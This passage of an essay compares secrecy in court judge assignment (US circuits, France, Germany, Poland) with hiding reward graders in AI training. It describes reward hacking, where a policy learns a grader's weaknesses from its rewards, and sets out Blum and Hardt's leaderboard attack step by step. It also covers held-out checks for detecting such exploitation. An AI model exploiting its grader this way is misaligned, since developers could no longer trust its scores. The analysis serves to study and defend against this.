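Federal appeals in the United States usually go to panels of three judges. The parties can't choose the panel, and courts differ in how early they announce it. According to Carlton Fields' *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, the D.C. Circuit names the judges 30 days before oral argument and the Eleventh Circuit two weeks before its session, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits give no advance notice. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, promised in its instructions for telephone hearings (2020) to post the names by 9 a.m. on the day of argument, about an hour before the hearings began. The Fourth Circuit's *Oral Argument Calendar* also withheld the names until the morning of argument.

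When a court names the judges determines what lawyers can still change. The D.C. Circuit used to name its panels before the parties filed their written arguments, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*. Lawyers could therefore write for the three judges who would hear the case. With 30 days' notice, they can still adapt the oral argument or settle, but if they learn the names on the morning of the hearing, they have little time for either.

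Announcing the panel early doesn't necessarily favour one side. Suppose winning an appeal would be worth $1 million to the company that brings it, and the company is equally likely to draw a panel that gives it an 80% chance of winning or one that gives it 20%. Before the announcement, the appeal is worth $500,000 on average. Afterwards it is worth either $800,000 or $200,000, and both sides can bargain with that in mind. The average across the two panels is still $500,000.

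A company with many similar appeals can gain more from learning early which judges will hear each one. It can settle the appeals before unfriendly panels and let friendly panels decide the rest, which produces favourable precedents for its later cases. An opponent with only one case has little reason to refuse a good settlement. Disclosing the panels late prevents this strategy.

However, late disclosure leaves lawyers less time to prepare and to notice that a judge has a conflict of interest. It also makes the court harder to check. When a court names the panel only on the morning of the hearing, outsiders can't see whether it replaced a judge after assigning the case. This matters because Chilton and Levy found signs that some appeals courts didn't form their panels randomly. The Federal Circuit may have once tried giving longer notice and then stopped, but the only account is a recollection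 in *Article suggestion*, a post on the patent law blog 717 Madison Place.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed criminal penalties under the penal code articles that punish misuse of personal data.

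The ban accompanied a plan to publish court decisions as open data. In the blog post *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, a witness to the official inquiry, reports that the inquiry feared people would use profiles to shop for courts and to campaign against individual judges. The inquiry's own recommendation for predictive tools was milder than a ban. It proposed transparency, light public oversight and certification, according to a government answer on the Assemblée nationale's website.

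As worded, the ban would make it a crime to publish reports like TRAC's on individual asylum judges, and it would be hard for researchers to measure how much such judges differ. Yet a lawyer who has appeared before a judge fifty times still knows how that judge tends to rule. Large firms can therefore keep using their private experience, while newcomers lose the statistics that might have made up for their lack of it.

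If a court assigns cases by an honest lottery, litigants can't choose their judge even without the ban, but they can use a judge's record to tailor their arguments or decide whether to settle. The ban's stronger justification is that it protects judges from personal campaigns, which a lottery doesn't do. A later amendment, also published by the Assemblée nationale, warned that private companies might still identify and rate judges, and called for a report on the risks.

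A court could publish how widely its judges' results vary but give the judges' names only to an oversight body. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, recommend this kind of division for automated decisions. They argue that it is more useful to ask what to disclose about a system, to whom and when, than to ask whether to disclose it.

### Germany's lawful judge

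Germany takes the opposite approach and makes the judge predictable. Under Article 101 of its constitution, the Basic Law, nobody may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. The Courts Constitution Act requires a committee of each court's judges to decide before the year begins how the court will distribute its cases, and the public can inspect the plan. The plan may assign cases by subject, by the area a case comes from or by the first letter of a party's name. In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court added that if a panel has more members than it needs for a case, written rules must determine in advance which of them will sit.

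Suppose Judge A hears cases against defendants whose names begin with A to K, and Judge B hears the rest. Someone who wants to sue Ms Müller can look up the plan and see that Judge B will hear the case, but can't change that, because the assignment depends on the defendant's name, which the plaintiff doesn't control.

The plan has to be written carefully. If it assigned cases by the first defendant listed in the complaint, a plaintiff suing Ms Müller and Mr Adler could choose the judge by choosing whom to list first. The plan could instead use the defendant whose name comes first alphabetically, but the plaintiff might then add a defendant called Abel, so the court would still need a way to deal with defendants who don't belong in the case.

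A single-judge division in Texas also has a general rule fixed in advance, since anyone can look up who hears cases in Wichita Falls. The difference is that the plaintiff decides where to file:

| How the court assigns cases | Can the plaintiff predict the judge? | Can the plaintiff change the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery | No | Possibly, by refiling |
| By the defendant's surname | Yes | Not with a single genuine defendant |
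| By the division where the plaintiff files | Yes, if only one judge sits there | Yes, by filing elsewhere |
| By rotation | Only by knowing whose turn is next | Yes, by waiting |

The German rule also prevents the people who run the court from choosing a judge after they see the case. But it doesn't stop lawyers from tailoring their arguments to the judge, and it doesn't make Judges A and B agree. A lottery makes tailoring harder, but only until the court announces which judge was drawn.

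### Who checks the draw?

Poland introduced a computerised lottery (SLPS) to assign cases to judges in January 2018. The Justice Ministry ran it and kept the details secret. A civil-society group spent four years trying to obtain the algorithm. The group cites media reports that the system repeatedly gave the same judge politically sensitive cases about the same person (Moje Państwo Foundation, 2021).

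Such coincidences are weak evidence of manipulation. If a court has ten judges who are equally likely to be drawn, three cases about one person will all go to the same judge 1% of the time. If a hundred people each had three cases, we would expect this to happen to one of them by luck. But the secrecy also made it hard for the ministry to show that the draws were fair.

In 2021 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the ministry had to disclose the algorithm. *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, an analysis from the University of Warsaw's DELab, notes that the judgment left some uncertainty about how far the right to public information extends to new technology. Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that another court refused to treat the program's source code as public information and that the group planned to appeal.

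The dispute has also reached the European Union's courts. According to a 2025 notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, one objection is that the parties had not seen the code of the system that assigned the judge and could not check it for errors or manipulation. Another is that the Justice Minister, a member of the executive, had developed the system.

Publishing the algorithm, or even the code, wouldn't be enough, because an official could secretly repeat the draw until a preferred judge comes up. Each draw would be fair and would follow the published algorithm, but with ten judges and up to ten draws, the official would get the preferred judge 65% of the time, by the same formula as for a plaintiff who refiles.

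To rule this out, the court would have to record every draw and use random numbers that its staff don't control. For example, it could publish the list of new cases and eligible judges, then feed the next state lottery's winning numbers into the program. Plaintiffs couldn't predict their judge before filing, and anyone could repeat the calculation afterwards.

In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, claimed that one person in the ministry had been able to determine which judge got which case. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) quotes him attributing the claim to IT specialists. Żurek wanted to replace the system, and no court is reported to have confirmed his claim.

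Under Żurek's new rules, the lottery picks only the rapporteur, the judge who leads the work on a case, and a court official selects the other two members of a three-judge panel. The headline of Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) is therefore an overstatement. Its concern is still reasonable, because two judges can outvote the third, and the article says the ministry chooses the people who run the courts. Żurek says the officials will have to follow a clear procedure. The system will resemble Germany's if that procedure fixes the other two judges before anyone has seen the case. But if the officials have discretion, they will have more control over the panel than they would under an honest lottery.

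### What each reward gives away

In AI training, the grader is usually hidden already. The policy that learned to write "Thought Process:" had no description of its grader, but it found the grader's weakness through its rewards.

Suppose a grader accepts 60% of answers that end with a summary and 50% of otherwise similar answers that don't. One verdict is almost no evidence of this preference. After 1,000 answers of each kind, the ten-point difference is about four and a half times the typical error from chance, so a statistician who saw only the verdicts could be confident that the grader liked summaries. Training makes summaries more common without performing this calculation.

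Hiding the grader's code and instructions still helps against AI agents that investigate their graders, because it forces them to rely on trial and error. But training gives them many chances to do that.

### A high score from coin tosses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that feedback can reveal a hidden test even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. They studied competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where participants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. In their simulation there were 12,000 yes-or-no labels. The leaderboard used 4,000 of them, and the other 8,000 played no part in the scores. The attack has three steps:

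1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A random list gets about 50% of the 4,000 labels right, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The lists that score above 50% average about 50.6%. Each kept list is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any of the labels that count, and a majority vote turns many slight advantages into a large one. If half the lists are kept, the normal approximation gives these results:

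| Random lists submitted | Combined list's score on the 4,000 leaderboard labels | Expected score on the other 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 74% | 50% |

The final list seems to come from a model that has learned something, but on new labels it is no more accurate than a coin toss. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard score also rose well above the score on the unused labels. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places was far too fine to stop the attack.

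Their remedy, the Ladder, gives a participant a new score only if the submission beats that participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Even with no margin, only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would be expected to set a new record, so the attacker would have only those to combine instead of about 500.

In theory, with k submissions and n labels behind the leaderboard, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n) under ordinary scoring. The Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of (log k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second by only 1.26.

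Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder did not distort the ranking of an honest contest. The evidence that it resists attacks comes from the simulation and the theory.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a participant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, because every new account starts without a previous best. The Alabama lawyers did something similar when they filed again with new plaintiffs. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack, which uses the information the Ladder reveals whenever it publishes a new best score. The Ladder would also need about a million labels to guarantee an error of no more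 than 0.01.

This remedy is hard to apply in AI training. A competition organiser can rank submissions without giving feedback on each one, but a policy learns from its rewards, so withholding most of them would slow down the learning of good answers as well as exploits.

### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Economists and computer scientists have studied secrecy in strategic classification, where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. A bank, for example, may keep its lending rule secret so that applicants can't game it.

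Suppose applicants with a score of at least 60 will repay their loans. Anyone can raise their apparent score by up to ten points, for example by opening extra credit cards, and will do so if it gets them a loan. A bank that expects this can publish a threshold of 70. Applicants who start between 60 and 70 raise their scores to 70 and get loans, while those below 60 can't reach it. The bank makes no mistakes, although some good applicants have to go to extra trouble.

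Now the bank hides the threshold, and applicants guess from their friends' experience that it is 68. Those who start between 60 and 68 raise their scores to 68, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing. The bank rejects all of them. Their guess is only two points too low, but every good applicant who starts between 60 and 70 loses a loan. If they had guessed 72, only those between 60 and 62 would have lost loans, because they would have thought the threshold was beyond their reach.

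Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with a hidden rule − error rate with the same rule made public

The paper also shows that secrecy must hurt the bank if it changes the decision for more than twice as many applicants as the bank would misjudge with a public rule. Suppose the bank misjudges 5% of applicants when the rule is public, and hiding the rule changes the decision for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections of old mistakes, so at least 7 must be new mistakes.

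Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the decision rule, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper and simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about four when they saw 4,096. Applicants with few social connections were harmed most, because they had fewer examples to learn from. The experiment treated the website's own risk scores as the truth, so it doesn't show how many people would have repaid.

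Secrecy can also help the decision-maker. If applicants could learn nothing and never changed their scores, the bank could set its threshold at 60 and make no mistakes, and nobody would waste effort. Ghalme and colleagues found cases where the price of opacity was negative. The bank has difficulty when secrecy is only partial, because applicants then know enough to react but the bank doesn't know what they believe.

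Changing the rule over time doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than with a public rule, and the number of mistakes can grow the longer people remember old rules.

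A middle course is to disclose the possible criteria but not which one will be used. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so cautious applicants have to prepare for both. They found that, in general, neither full disclosure nor full secrecy gives the most accurate decisions. A court that publishes its pool of judges and then draws one does something similar, because the lawyers have to prepare a case that could persuade any of them.

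### Announcing a random rule

A decision-maker can also publish a rule that is partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half of all applicants are qualified. The others can make themselves look qualified, but doing so takes away half the benefit of being accepted. If the decision-maker accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants will fake it and only half the decisions will be correct, the same as if it rejected everyone.

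Suppose the decision-maker instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and half of those who don't. Faking now raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That gain of 0.5 only equals the cost of faking, so nobody has a reason to fake. The decision-maker is right about all of the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, which makes 75% of decisions correct overall.

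Once everyone has applied honestly, the decision-maker can see who is unqualified and would do better to reject all of them than to follow the random rule. If applicants expect that, they will fake their qualifications after all. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions, any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the decision-maker this incentive to abandon it. Such a rule therefore works only if the decision-maker can be held to it. The law may also forbid treating identical applicants differently, although courts routinely treat identical litigants differently when they assign cases at random among judges who disagree.

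This kind of randomness offers little protection in training. It deters people because faking takes effort, but a policy can write "{" more easily than a solution. If faking took no effort in the example, the decision-maker could remove the incentive to fake only by accepting both groups equally often, which would make the decision uninformative.

### What a held-out check can do

Unlike a hidden training grader, a held-out check gives the policy no feedback to learn from. It can still reveal exploitation to the developer, as Zhou's answer key did.

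When there is no answer key, developers often check the grader against a stronger model. In experiments on random criteria, Yang and colleagues had both the training grader and a stronger model score the same test answers. They tracked the share of criteria that the training grader marked as met but the stronger model rejected. A growing share suggests that the policy is exploiting its grader, though they caution that the stronger model "is not ground truth".

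A held-out check can also miss exploitation if it uses the same rubric as the training grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three advanced models from different families to check policies trained against a single grader. A stronger training grader reduced exploitation but didn't end it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders that followed the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged the answers without the rubric preferred the original.

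Even a perfect check can't prevent exploitation by itself. If a developer sees the warning and continues training with the same grader, the policy will keep learning the same exploit. The developer has to stop training, go back to an earlier version or repair the grader.

The check loses some of its independence when the developer acts on its results. If the developer uses it to choose among saved versions of a policy, the chosen version will tend to look better than it is, because of the winner's curse. If the developer also keeps changing the grader until the check gives good results, the check becomes part of the selection process, much as the leaderboard did for Blum and Hardt's attacker.

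Developers can limit this by using the check rarely and saving another to use once at the end. Kaggle does something similar. In the competition that Blum and Hardt reran, 3,600 test items determined the public leaderboard and 8,400 determined the final ranking, which participants saw only after the competition closed.

### Why secrecy costs more in law

The trucking company can't comply with a safety regulation it isn't allowed to read. If it loses in court, it needs the judge's reasons to decide whether to appeal. People have a right to know the rules that govern them, even though some will use that knowledge to look for loopholes. A developer has no comparable duty to tell a model in training how its grader works. If hiding the grader makes training less effective, that mainly hurts the developer and the model's users.

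A developer can also give the policy the criteria for a good answer without revealing how its answers will be tested, as a school publishes a syllabus but not the exam questions. Similarly, the Federal Circuit hides the names of the judges hearing a case until the morning of argument, but the law they apply is public.

Hiding a grader from the policy doesn't justify hiding it from everyone else. Cofone and Strandburg warn that organisations may cite the risk of gaming to hide bias or poor work, so outsiders shouldn't simply accept the claim. They suggest that organisations can disclose error rates, including how errors are distributed between groups, without helping people game a system, and that suspicious patterns should trigger further disclosure. A developer could likewise publish a grader's error rates and let independent auditors examine the grader and the held-out questions in private.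 Putting the questions online would be riskier, because they could end up in the next model's training data.
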